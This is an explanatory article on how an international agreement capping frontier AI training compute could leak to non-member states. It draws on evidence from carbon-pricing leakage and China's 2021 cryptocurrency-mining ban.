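# Leakage of frontier AI development to states outside an agreement

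## What leakage is and how it is measured

Leakage is an increase in an activity outside an agreement because the agreement restricts it inside. The term is most familiar from climate policy, where a carbon price in one country may push steelmaking and its emissions into another. An agreement that limits the most advanced artificial intelligence could cause leakage too. Suppose the member states cap the amount of computation that anyone may use to train a single AI model. A developer in a member state has a model half finished when the cap takes effect. A non-member state has no cap and can offer electricity and a data centre. If the developer finishes the model there, the members will have lost the work without preventing the model from being built.

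### Compute, training runs and thresholds

A frontier AI model consists largely of its weights, billions or trillions of numbers that determine what it does. A training run is the computation that produces them. In the first stage, pretraining, thousands of specialised chips adjust the weights over weeks or months until the model predicts text well. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good answers, and the model gets better at writing code or solving scientific problems. Compute is the computing power used for training. Developers measure it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic calculations.

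"Frontier AI" is a loose name for the leading models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) uses it for the general-purpose models that have been trained with the most compute so far and that may endanger national security. Training OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2×10²¹ FLOP, and training GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. It also finds that training compute at the frontier has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

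Many proposals to limit frontier AI set the limit in compute, because a developer can estimate a training run's operation count before it starts. Regulating what a model can do would be more direct, as Belfield concedes, but governments often learn that only after training, when someone may already have stolen or misused the model. A covered run is one large enough to fall under the limit, and opinions differ widely on how large that should be. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor it from 10²² upwards. By 2024, according to Belfield, 10²⁶ had become the standard trigger for extra scrutiny in domestic rules. The gap matters in practice because about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025, according to an estimate cited in MIRI's *Summary*, a short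 guide to the same draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Operation counts have also become a poorer guide to capability. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June.

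This matters for leakage because a smaller run needs fewer chips, so more places could host it. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, and guessed that a model comparable to Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP with the newest methods. These are outsiders' guesses about private data. Still, any threshold that stays fixed while algorithms improve will cover a shrinking share of the runs that matter, and a run below it counts as neither a breach nor leakage, wherever it happens.

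### The leakage rate

The usual measure is a ratio. IPCC (2007), the fourth assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that take action, divided by the reduction within them. For an AI agreement the leakage rate is

L = (increase outside caused by the agreement) / (reduction inside)

Both terms compare the world under the agreement with the same world without it. The panel's 2014 definition, which the biodiversity body IPBES reproduces in its glossary entry *leakage effect*, makes this explicit by measuring reductions "relative to a baseline". The baseline matters in a field that grows as fast as AI, because members could train more this year than last and still have cut their training by half relative to it.

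In a hypothetical example, without an agreement, members would use 100 units of compute a year on covered runs and non-members 20, for a world total of 120. The agreement reduces members' use by 60, to 40. How much the world total changes also depends on how much compute non-members then use.

| What non-members do | Their compute | Increase outside | L | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as planned | 20 | 0 | 0% | 60 |
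| Take over some of the members' activity | 35 | 15 | 25% | 75 |
| Expand by more than the members cut | 92 | 72 | 120% | 132 |
| Follow the members' restraint | 14 | −6 | −10% | 54 |

At 25 per cent leakage, the agreement keeps three quarters of its direct effect. Above 100 per cent, more of the restricted activity happens worldwide than would have happened with no agreement.

Climate economists have found rates that high in models. In *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage*, Babiker (2005) modelled energy-intensive industry as a few firms that compete strategically and produce more cheaply at larger scale, and found leakage of up to 130 per cent under some assumptions. In its assessment, the IPCC considered such outcomes unlikely. Industries that can easily move abroad accounted for only 15 to 20 per cent of industrialised countries' emissions, and governments tended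 to exempt or protect them. Transport costs and local market conditions also keep production near its buyers.

Those reassurances do not apply well to AI. Frontier training is done by a few firms with very large fixed costs, which is closer to Babiker's assumptions than to the textbook competitive market, and a finished model can be sent across a border over a network at almost no cost. High leakage rates are therefore conceivable, provided that the non-member can get the chips.

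Leakage rates can be negative for several reasons. *Negative Leakage* (Fullerton, Karney and Baylis, 2011) cites earlier work in which outsiders grow richer and tighten their own pollution rules, or adopt cleaner technology that the restriction brought about. The paper's own model adds another reason. Firms that face a higher carbon tax invest in equipment to reduce emissions, which draws capital away from the untaxed region and shrinks output and emissions there. Leakage is negative overall when firms can easily replace carbon with capital and consumers cannot easily switch to the untaxed goods. In a numerical illustration, a 10 per cent rise in the tax changes emissions elsewhere by between +4 and −4 per cent, depending on how easy each kind of substitution is. This shows that negative leakage is possible but is little guide to its likely size.

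An AI agreement could produce a negative leakage rate, most obviously through political influence, if a non-member sees members living with a cap and adopts one of its own. It could conceivably also draw resources away from non-members, if developers in member states move engineers and chips to permitted work and outbid projects abroad for them. No one has tested either effect on an AI agreement.

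### Existing programmes and secret cheating

People often use the word leakage for two other things that weaken an agreement.

One is a programme that a non-member would have run anyway, as with the 20 units in the example. The agreement did not cause them, so they add nothing to the numerator, and the top row of the table shows a leakage rate of zero. But they may include the project that matters most. If the best developer outside was a year behind the best developer inside, a cap on the members puts the outsider ahead after about a year, even though the leakage rate is still zero.

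Outside observers cannot easily distinguish an existing programme from a response to the agreement. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, split a country's best response to other countries' emission cuts into free riding, substitution (leakage in the narrow sense), and an income effect. A government that doubles its AI budget because the leaders have stopped and it could now take first place is likewise responding to the agreement, even though nothing has moved across a border. The formula for L counts only the extra budget, but an observer sees only the total and has to estimate what the government would have spent without the agreement.

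The location of AI chips gives a rough idea of how much computing capacity an agreement would leave outside from the start. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. An agreement between those two states would leave less than a fifth of this compute outside. An agreement that included every state except China would leave about a tenth outside, but that tenth already supports frontier developers. These figures cover only where the chips are, and their users may be in other states.

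Secret cheating is a breach by a member, such as a covered run in a hidden data centre on its own territory. It raises the leakage rate by shrinking the denominator, which is the members' true reduction. Suppose that members report a cut of 60 units but 10 of those units continue in secret. The true reduction is 50, so if 15 units moved abroad, leakage is 30 per cent instead of 25. Inspections and intelligence work can expose cheating, but they do not address a non-member's data centre that operates openly and breaks no promise. Members can address that only by bringing in more states, controlling supplies, or adopting rules that follow their own companies abroad. Under such rules, a company's secret training in a non-member state is both cheating and leakage.

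### The routes out

Frontier AI work could leave an agreement, or grow up outside it, in five ways:

- Sellers ship chips to a non-member, openly or by smuggling, and investors build data centres there.
- A developer stays at home and rents computing power in a non-member over a network (remote access).
- A company moves its legal seat, or places a subsidiary, in a state with weaker rules, which is a form of jurisdictional arbitrage.
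- Researchers emigrate or change employers and take their know-how with them, while other know-how travels in publications, stolen files and downloadable models.
- Developers in non-members win the customers and investment that developers in members lose.

A single project may use several of these at once, for instance a foreign subsidiary that rents chips and hires engineers from the parent company.

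The loss of customers and investment resembles what climate economists call the competitiveness channel. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), a review of the research, lists it as one of five channels. Another is energy prices. When the regulated countries burn less fuel, fuel gets cheaper and other countries burn more. The same could happen with chips if members bought fewer of them and manufacturers were still free to sell the surplus elsewhere. The spread of technology, however, probably has the opposite effect in AI from the one it has in climate. A cleaner industrial process that spreads abroad lowers emissions there, which climate economists count as negative leakage, whereas a more efficient training method that spreads abroad lets a non-member build a stronger model with the chips it has.

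### Delay as a second measure

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate wherever it comes from, so a percentage is a fairly good measure of carbon leakage, though a literature review that the IPCC cites found a simple indicator insufficient for policymaking. A percentage is a worse measure of AI leakage, because the harm that an agreement is meant to prevent might come from one model.

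The leakage rate can understate or overstate the consequences of leakage. If members cancel fifty covered runs of equal size and one of them moves abroad, the rate is 2 per cent. But if that run produces the first model able to carry out AI research by itself, the members have prevented very little, and anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can use the model. The rate would be high and the consequences modest if non-members took over a great deal of training that stayed well behind the frontier.

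Delay avoids this problem. It is the time an agreement gains before anyone, inside or outside, reaches a given capability:

Delay = (date of first arrival with the agreement) − (date of first arrival without it)

Suppose the leading developer in a member state would get there in 24 months and the leading developer outside in 36. The cap stops the insider. Without any leakage the delay is 12 months. Now let a few experienced engineers and a rented data centre bring the outsider's date forward to month 30. The delay has halved, though the compute that moved may be too small to show up in L. (An arrival before month 24 would mean that the agreement had hastened what it was meant to put off.)

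Work that the agreement permits also shortens the delay. Scher and colleagues expect that by the time any agreement takes effect, a training run at their 10²⁴ limit will yield a more capable model than it would today, because algorithms and data keep improving. This is one reason their draft agreement restricts some research as well as large training runs.

They also give two rough estimates. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused, without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Both estimates are based on how far existing programmes are behind the leaders, so neither requires any chips or people to move.

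The numbers are based on a comparison of models from late 2025, when followers could still learn from what the leaders published and sold. Followers might slow down if they had nobody ahead to imitate, or speed up if the leaders' staff and hardware moved to them. Catching up with the frontier is also different from reaching superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues say the time between the two is unclear.

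Delay is harder to calculate than the leakage rate. Calculating delay requires choosing which capability counts and then forecasting two dates for it, one of them in a counterfactual scenario. The leakage rate requires only one counterfactual scenario and no forecast of what a model of a given size will be able to do.

### Agreements under discussion

The proposals of 2025 and 2026 range from a halt to a slower pace. At the strict end, the draft by Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, and tries to bring in every other state. MIRI describes a gradual path to such an agreement, in which states first jointly promise not to use AI for attacks such as those on critical infrastructure, then give advance notice of major training runs, and finally accept verified limits. Belfield's older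 scheme would let frontier training continue under supervision. States could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their domestic regulation, an arrangement with nuclear precedents.

Calls for a slower pace have come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for coordination on pacing. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers compare progress by how well their models predict text, measured as perplexity or loss. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that each company would adopt common limits and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough.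 Kaplan welcomes the data but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss measures only pretraining, so a model could improve a good deal through reinforcement learning without any change in the number. Such promises would also bind only the companies that made them.

No binding agreement among states currently limits frontier AI development, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the one they propose does not yet exist. Leakage from such an agreement can therefore be studied only ex ante, by modelling a policy's effects in advance. Ex-post studies, which measure effects afterwards, have to come from other fields. Chen and colleagues found dozens of studies of each kind on emissions trading alone.

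## What carbon pricing shows about production moving abroad

Economists have studied leakage from carbon pricing for decades, mostly in emissions trading systems. In these systems, a government caps the total emissions of covered power stations and factories and gives or sells them allowances up to that total. Firms may trade the allowances, and each year they must hand in enough to match their emissions. The European Union started its system in 2005. By 2025 there were 38 such systems, covering about 23 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, according to the February 2026 review by Chen and colleagues. Many places still have no carbon price, so companies can avoid one by moving production there.

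### How a carbon price raises emissions elsewhere

Suppose a steelworks emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide for every tonne of steel, and an allowance to emit one tonne costs €70. Each tonne of steel then costs €140 more to make, while costs at a rival mill in a country without a carbon price stay the same. If the steelmaker passes the cost on, some customers switch to the rival, and the rival makes more steel. Emissions fall at home and rise abroad, and the rise may be larger than the fall if the rival emits more per tonne of steel.

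If the steelmaker absorbs the cost instead, it keeps its customers but earns less. Production stays where it is at first. When a furnace needs replacing a few years later, the company compares sites. The unregulated country now has an advantage of €140 a tonne, so the new furnace may go there.

Cheaper fuel spreads the effect to firms that never competed with the steelmaker, even if no factory moves.

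Cleaner technology has the opposite effect. For instance, the carbon price might lead the steelmaker to develop a more efficient furnace, which mills abroad then copy.

Production can also shift within the regulated region, because governments usually exempt small emitters. Two modelling studies in the review found that such thresholds shift business to exempt firms, which pollute more. A compute threshold might similarly encourage developers to plan training runs just below it.

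### What the models predict

Chen and colleagues searched two databases of academic papers in May 2024 and kept 41 ex-ante modelling studies and 38 ex-post studies. They dropped 15 of the ex-post studies because of a medium or high risk of bias, for instance from a badly chosen control group. They kept all the modelling studies because they had no standard test of quality for them.

Twenty-five of the modelling studies gave leakage rates that could be compared, ranging from about −8 to 90 per cent with a mean of 27 per cent. All were below the 130 per cent that Babiker found under some assumptions. At the mean rate, increases elsewhere offset roughly a quarter of the emissions reduction, though the review presents the mean as an illustration rather than a forecast for any particular scheme.

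The review used a regression on 217 estimates from these studies to explain the spread. Each additional 10 percentage points of global emissions covered by the scheme was associated with a leakage rate about 4.7 points lower. Measures against leakage, either charges on the carbon content of imports or subsidies tied to a firm's output, lowered the rate by about 9 points. When the review tested the two separately, only the import charges had a statistically significant effect. Higher carbon prices were associated with slightly less leakage.

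Estimated leakage rates also varied with the type of model. About two thirds of the studies used computable general equilibrium models, which simulate a whole economy and let prices adjust until supply meets demand in every market. These models produced leakage rates 17 points lower than other models, many of which cover only energy or a single heavy industry. All of these figures come from economists' models, so they are evidence about actual leakage only to the extent that the models are right.

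Which states join can matter more than the average slope suggests. In a model by Paroussos and colleagues (2015), which the review cites, leakage through competition falls from 28 per cent to 3 per cent if China joins the EU's effort. On the average slope, a fall that large would take more than 50 extra points of global coverage, well beyond China's share of world emissions. China has this effect in the model because its large market and energy-intensive industry make it the natural destination for production leaving Europe. For leakage through fuel prices, Boeters and Bollen (2012) found that a coalition instead needs the countries that export fuel.

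### What happened in practice

Studies of what happened after a carbon price took effect rarely estimate a leakage rate. Most compare firms, plants or trade flows that the price affected with similar ones that it did not. Chen and colleagues sorted the better studies into four groups and pooled the results in each.

| What the studies measured | Studies pooled | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
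|---|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 3 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Transfers of emissions within firms | 4 | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Electricity trade between US states | 4 | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Investment | 4 | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

A positive number suggests leakage. The groups measure different things, so effect sizes cannot be compared across rows. An interval that includes zero means the studies are consistent with no effect.

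The pooled studies of goods trade found nothing significant. In *Carbon Leakage through Supply Chain Adjustments*, Wang (2025) looked for a subtler change in where European industries buy their materials. Wang used sudden movements in the carbon price around policy announcements, which helps to separate the effect of policy from that of the business cycle. After such a shock, the share of carbon-intensive inputs from eight emerging economies, including China and India, rose by about 0.2 percentage points within two years and then returned to its earlier level. That share was only about 4.5 per cent in 2000 and a little over 6 per cent in 2020, so the change is small but not trivial. Wang did not measure emissions.

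Multinational companies are an obvious place to look for leakage, since they can move production between plants they already own. One study in the review found no significant sign that they did this in response to the EU's emissions trading system. In and around Tokyo, companies with some plants under a trading system cut emissions at their other plants too. Under China's regional pilot schemes, however, regulated firms shifted emissions to sister firms outside the schemes.

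The clearest effects are on investment. Within about three years, the Chinese pilots led firms to set up subsidiaries in regions without a carbon price, in China and abroad, even though the pilots' carbon price averaged only $5 a tonne. Studies of Italian and German firms under the EU's system also found that they invested more abroad, especially in industries that trade heavily or need little fixed capital. Another European study found that polluting industries tended to do the same, but that the overall amount was small.

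The evidence on electricity is less clear. Power companies in California and in the north-eastern states of the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative can buy power from neighbouring states that have no carbon price. The pooled effect looks large, but results vary so much between studies that it is not statistically significant. The only statistically significant effect is a small increase in coal-fired generation outside the regulated states. Much of the imported power came from gas plants and replaced coal-fired power in the regulated states, so total emissions could fall despite some leakage.

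Models of the power sector give much higher figures. Two studies in the review put leakage at 45 and 42 per cent. The second, by Daubanes and colleagues (2021), also reports that when American power stations switched from coal to gas, the United States exported more coal and the world produced more gas. According to the review, including those fuels could bring total leakage above 100 per cent, although this is not a measured result. Estimates therefore depend heavily on which effects a study counts.

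### Why the models and the measurements differ

The trade studies probably found little leakage mainly because European heavy industry hardly paid the carbon price. Most of them cover the first three phases of the EU's system, up to 2020, when governments gave vulnerable industries generous free allowances. Prices were also low for much of that period. Studies of those years can show that carbon pricing caused little leakage while industry was largely protected from it, but not that it would cause little leakage without that protection.

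In 2021 the EU changed its rules on which sectors qualify for free allowances, and the free share of allowances fell from above 80 per cent to below 40 per cent. *Summaries of 3rd Conference and 3rd Workshop on model-based assessments* (Ekins and Osorio) describes a study by Alder and colleagues (2025) that compared manufacturers that lost free allowances with those that kept them. Those that lost them cut their emissions by more than 10 per cent, but their turnover and employment fell by a similar proportion, so the cut seems to reflect lower output more than cleaner production. The study did not trace whether competitors abroad replaced the lost output, so the result is consistent with leakage but does not establish it.

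Heavy plants are also hard to move. Wang cites earlier research that attributes this to high transport costs, expensive fixed equipment, and the advantages of being near suppliers and skilled workers. The trade studies therefore cover years when owners had little choice but to keep running their existing factories. A decision to build the next plant elsewhere appears in investment data long before it appears in trade data.

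Each method misses some leakage. If a carbon price makes coal cheaper worldwide, a study that compares regulated with unregulated firms misses the effect, because both groups can buy the cheaper coal. Economy-wide models include fuel prices, but many assume that capital cannot move between countries, which rules out the investment leakage that the ex-post studies detect most clearly. The models also take their trade responses from historical data, so their leakage estimates will be too low if firms respond more strongly to a lasting carbon price than they did to past changes in cost.

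So the lack of a significant effect in the trade data is not good evidence that leakage is close to zero, and it does not confirm the 27 per cent figure either. It is easier to say which activity moves first than how much moves in total.

### The EU's carbon border charge

Free allowances reduce leakage by shielding the firms most likely to leave from the carbon price, but this also removes most of the pressure on them to cut emissions. The EU is now replacing free allowances with the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, a charge on the emissions from making imported steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. ICAP's *EU CBAM enters compliance phase and outlines path ahead* reports that importers of 50 tonnes or more of these goods a year must declare the emissions and surrender certificates priced in line with EU allowances. The obligation began on 1 January 2026, but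 the first certificates are not due until 30 September 2027. Free allowances for the same industries shrink by 2.5 per cent a year in 2026 and 2027, and the charge does not reach its full level until 2034.

The charge has several gaps. It applies only to goods entering the EU, so it doesn't help European firms that lose their free allowances and compete abroad with rivals who pay no carbon price. *EU CBAM could offer less protection to steelmakers than free ETS allowances* (Haas, 2026) reports that the economists Christoph Böhringer and Knut Einar Rosendahl expect exporting steelmakers to be among the worst affected. Foreign producers can also send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere without changing how they make any of it, which is called resource shuffling. And a charge on steel alone gives manufacturers a reason to make steel products abroad and import those instead.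 The European Commission had proposed extending the charge to 180 such products. *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause* (Silva, 2026) reports a provisional deal in December 2026 to cover 417 from 2028.

There is still little observed evidence of the charge's effects. Importers had to report emissions from October 2023, and a year later the Centre for European Reform's *Learning from CBAM's transitional phase* found no discernible change in trade. In January 2026, analysts at S&P Global saw steel and fertiliser imports drop in the first week and apparently recover in the second, but thought it was too early to judge. The European Commission's first report on how the mechanism works is due by the end of 2027.

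The most informative study so far, *Even the Announcement Matters* (Aytun, Berg and colleagues, 2026), examines how Turkish manufacturers reacted to the EU's carbon border charge before they had to pay it. It compares firms whose exports the charge would hit hard with less exposed firms. For each standard deviation of extra exposure, exports of the affected goods to the EU were 3.2 per cent lower after the announcement, and exports to other countries were 5.5 per cent higher. The more exposed firms also bought less equipment for green production. Over this short period, the prospect of the charge changed where Turkish goods were sold but did little to make their production cleaner.

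California's record is longer and more encouraging, though it covers only electricity. The state has charged for the carbon in imported power since 2013. Dilek and colleagues (2025), whose work Ekins and Osorio also summarise, attribute 53 megawatts of extra renewable capacity in Arizona and 107 in Nevada to this charge. Border charges may also influence governments. The Centre for European Reform credits the EU's charge with encouraging other countries to adopt their own carbon prices, which would reduce leakage because more emissions would be priced.

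### What carries over to an AI agreement

The finding about coverage probably carries over to AI best. Each state that joins removes a place for the work to go, whether that work is steelmaking or a covered training run. An AI agreement would also start from a better position, because most of the compute has gone to one state, the United States. The slope of 4.7 points comes from models of heavy industry and energy and should not be applied to chips. The example of China and the EU is a better guide, and by that example the most valuable state to recruit is the one where the restricted work would otherwise go.

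New investment would probably move abroad before existing facilities do, as it did under the Chinese pilots. For AI, the early signs would be plans and financing for data centres in non-members while members' own data centres were still full of chips. Existing facilities may also delay relocation less for AI than for steel, because a blast furnace can run for decades, whereas AI developers replace their chips every few years and can choose a new site each time.

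The EU kept leakage low by exempting the industries most likely to leave. An AI agreement could not do the same, because those most likely to leave would be the frontier developers, and exempting them would defeat its purpose. A border charge would not help much either. It would not affect a developer in a non-member state that sells nothing to members, and the Turkish exporters show how readily firms can turn to other markets.

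The largest difference is that a carbon price raises the cost of each additional tonne but does not forbid producing it. The steelmaker in the example can pay €140 a tonne and stay, and will do so whenever moving would cost more. A developer under a cap cannot pay to go ahead with a covered run. It can shrink the run, abandon it or take it abroad, and its incentive to go abroad depends on the full value it expects from the model. If it expects billions, that incentive could be far stronger than any that the carbon prices in these studies gave a factory. The weak link between carbon prices and leakage therefore does not show that a prohibition would cause little leakage. China's ban on cryptocurrency mining is a closer precedent, because it outlawed an activity that also runs on specialised chips and cheap electricity.

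## What happened when China banned cryptocurrency mining

In May 2021 China outlawed cryptocurrency mining, although nearly half of the world's Bitcoin mining took place there. Researchers have since measured where the machines went and how much of the ban's effect their relocation undid.

Bitcoin relies on miners, rather than a central bank, to keep its accounts. Miners compete to add the next batch of transactions to a shared ledger by guessing the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and whoever finds it first earns new coins. Their machines are boxes of specialised chips that guess independently of one another, so an owner can unplug them, truck them to a place with cheaper electricity and start again with little more than a power supply and an internet connection.

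Chinese miners moved between provinces every year to use cheap hydropower in the rainy season. According to *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021), Sichuan's share of the country's mining rose from 14.9 to 61.1 per cent during the 2020 rainy season. The share of Xinjiang, where miners mainly used coal power, fell from 55.1 to 9.6 per cent.

### Where the machines went

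Rauchs worked at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which locates miners by the internet addresses they use to connect to mining pools. A pool is a group of miners who combine their computing power and share the proceeds. The pools that supplied data made up about 37 per cent of the Bitcoin network. The table combines these figures with later ones from Rauchs's *Geographic shift* (2021) and Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The last column comes from a different tracker, Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026).

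| Share of Bitcoin computing power | Sept 2019 | April 2021 | Aug 2021 | Jan 2022 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | 0% | 21.1% | 12.0% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 37.4% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | 1.8% |

China's share of mining had been falling for well over a year before the ban, so comparing 2019 with 2022 would wrongly attribute the whole shift to the ban. On 21 May 2021, a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, promised a crackdown, and within four weeks the four provinces with about 90 per cent of Chinese mining had all ordered miners to stop. The Bitcoin network's computing power fell by 38 per cent in June.

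The network's computing power had almost returned to its pre-ban level by 21 December 2021, and it set a record in February 2022. Computing power in the United States rose from 26 exahashes per second (an exahash is a billion billion guesses) in June 2021 to 71 in January 2022. Forkast reported at the time that Poolin, a large mining pool, had sent executives to Austin, Texas, to speed up its move.

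This recovery does not mean that leakage was 100 per cent, because miners would have bought many new machines in 2021 without any ban, and newer machines make more guesses for the same electricity. But the ban also gave miners elsewhere a reason to expand. Bitcoin pays out roughly the same number of coins however many miners compete, so those who remained earned more when Chinese miners switched off.

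Some miners never left China. Reported Chinese mining jumped from zero in August to 22 per cent of the world total in September. Cambridge Judge Business School doubted that miners could have found or built hidden sites on that scale in a month. It thought it more likely that many had kept mining and disguised their locations until they felt safe. If so, the zero in the table is wrong. The hidden mining also continued. *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (Reuters, November 2025) put China's share at 14 per cent and attributed the revival to cheap electricity and a boom in data centres. This is secret cheating, which raises the leakage rate even though no machines move abroad.

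### Kazakhstan's short career as a haven

Kazakhstan, next door to China, offered miners cheap power. The company BitFuFu shipped 80,000 machines there from China in 2021. By late that year, mining in Kazakhstan was drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, two thirds of it for illegal operators, according to local estimates in the Pulitzer Center's *With 'fully legal' cryptocurrencies, the country hopes to compete*. National electricity consumption rose by 8 per cent in 2021, compared with the usual 1 or 2 per cent, according to *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan*, and blackouts followed.

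The country got little in exchange. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, complained that "we practically do not see financial returns", according to Fortune (2021). The government cut off the miners' electricity in January 2022. It also raised their taxes and began to pursue unregistered farms. Forkast reported that about nine companies started moving equipment out in one week, and that BitFuFu had decided to move its servers to North America. Engineers at one site in Ekibastuz, which had held 10,500 machines, boxed them up for their owners in China and the United States.

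A haven may impose restrictions without pressure from abroad, as Kazakhstan did when mining contributed to power shortages. Its restrictions did little to reduce mining worldwide because the owners could still move elsewhere. A government that wanted frontier AI for military or economic advantage might also tolerate shortages that Kazakhstan would not accept for Bitcoin.

### How much of the ban's effect leaked

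*The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) uses electricity consumption to estimate how much mining the ban moved. Shares of computing power show only where miners were, and electricity use is harder to disguise than an internet address. The study compares the four Chinese mining provinces with the other 27, month by month from January 2018 to July 2023, and controls for weather, seasons and each province's existing trend.

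After the ban, each mining province used an average of 1,170 gigawatt-hours (GWh) less electricity a month than the comparison implied, a fall of 5 per cent. The total of 4,679 GWh was 0.59 per cent of China's electricity consumption. Sichuan showed no fall, perhaps because its many small dams let miners keep operating off the grid and its government was slower to enforce the ban. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average includes zero, but a second statistical method gave a similar figure with less uncertainty.

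Customs records show that Chinese exports of mining equipment to the main mining countries rose by about 30 per cent after the ban, relative to similar products. The United States had the largest increase, roughly $34 million a month. Within the United States, the machines went mainly to states that already had a mining industry, such as Texas and Georgia. These states' imports of the machines rose by 89 per cent relative to the comparison group.

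Electricity use also rose in the five American states that George and colleagues classed as mining hubs. Each used 416 GWh a month more than expected from the comparison, or 2,078 GWh a month in total. Businesses, not households, accounted for the increase. Much of the extra power came from old coal plants, which ran about 1.8 hours longer a day.

George and colleagues calculated leakage by including both countries in one regression. They concluded that relocation offset 31 per cent of the ban's effect on electricity use and 37 per cent of its effect on fossil-fuel generation.

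These percentages look too low, given the regression behind them. It produces a figure of 1,692 GWh for each Chinese mining province, which the calculation treats as the fall in that province. But the figure is the difference between the Chinese change and the American one, so it already includes the American rise of 419 GWh. Without that rise, the Chinese fall is 1,273 GWh, much closer to the 1,170 from the comparison within China. The leakage rate for electricity is then

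L = (5 × 419) / (4 × 1,273) = 41%

The same correction raises the rate for fossil-fuel generation from 37 to 54 per cent. The separate estimates for the two countries also suggest a higher rate, since 2,078 divided by 4,679 is 44 per cent.

The calculation also counts only machines that went to the United States. Kazakhstan's 1.5 gigawatts of mining, running around the clock, would use about 1,080 GWh a month, half as much as the whole American increase. But some of that mining was there before the ban, and much of it had gone by mid-2022.

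On the other hand, some of the American increase may have nothing to do with mining. California's electricity use rose by 759 GWh a month and Georgia's by only 172, although Cambridge's data showed almost four times as much mining in Georgia. George and colleagues found no press reports of large mining sites in California, and when they reclassified it as a non-mining state, the average rise fell to 313 GWh. If four states each rose by that amount, leakage would be about 27 per cent of the 4,679 GWh fall in China. Leakage in the first two years therefore seems to have been between a quarter and a half. The ban reduced mining worldwide, but a substantial part of the industry moved within months. Studies of carbon pricing, by contrast, found little movement in goods trade over many years.

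### Chips that change jobs without moving

George and colleagues also studied a case in which the hardware was put to a new use. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, abolished mining on 15 September 2022. Its new system chooses who updates the ledger according to the coins they pledge as collateral, and uses an estimated 99.95 per cent less energy. The change applied to all Ethereum miners worldwide at once, so nobody could avoid it by moving abroad.

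Ethereum's miners, however, mostly used graphics processing units (GPUs), which can do many kinds of computation. Within days of the change, there was a jump in the computing power devoted to other currencies that GPUs can mine. Bitcoin saw no such jump, because mining it profitably takes chips built for that one task. Across the currencies that George and colleagues counted as substitutes, computing power rose by 245 terahashes (trillion guesses) per second, compared with Ethereum's total of about 830 before the change. This suggests that switching offset about 30 per cent of the reduction.

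This is a rough approximation, since a guess in one currency can take more work than a guess in another. About a quarter of the increase came from Litecoin and Dogecoin, which people mine mainly with machines built for those currencies. Without those two, the offset is 22 per cent. The method measures only the sudden jump, so it does not account for GPUs that went to other industries later, or for miners who switched currencies and soon gave up.

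AI developers use GPUs and similarly flexible chips, so the same thing could happen under an agreement that limits only the largest training runs. Developers in a member state could use the chips they had used for covered runs to run existing models, train smaller ones, or look for more efficient training methods. None of this is leakage, but better training methods could shorten the delay that the agreement creates.

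The flexibility is more dangerous outside the agreement, where a company could build a data centre to serve chatbots or render films and later use it for a covered training run, if the chips and the network between them were good enough. A count of the data centres built for frontier training would therefore underestimate a haven's capacity for covered runs.

### How far AI training resembles mining

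A frontier training run is much harder to relocate than a mining farm. Mining machines work independently, so a farm can lose half of them and keep running the rest, and a Bitcoin miner can operate from a small hidden site beside a dam. The chips in a training cluster work on one model and must keep exchanging results, which requires very fast connections among thousands of them. The cluster also needs a large power supply, heavy cooling and engineers who can keep the run going for weeks, so a small hidden site would not be enough.

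George and colleagues draw a similar contrast when they discuss how far their results apply elsewhere. They note that miners who are unsure of the rules often keep their machines in containers they can move quickly, while AI companies invest more in fixed equipment such as advanced cooling and fibre-optic connections. They expect AI data centres to be less mobile than mining farms in the short term, but still more mobile than traditional heavy industry.

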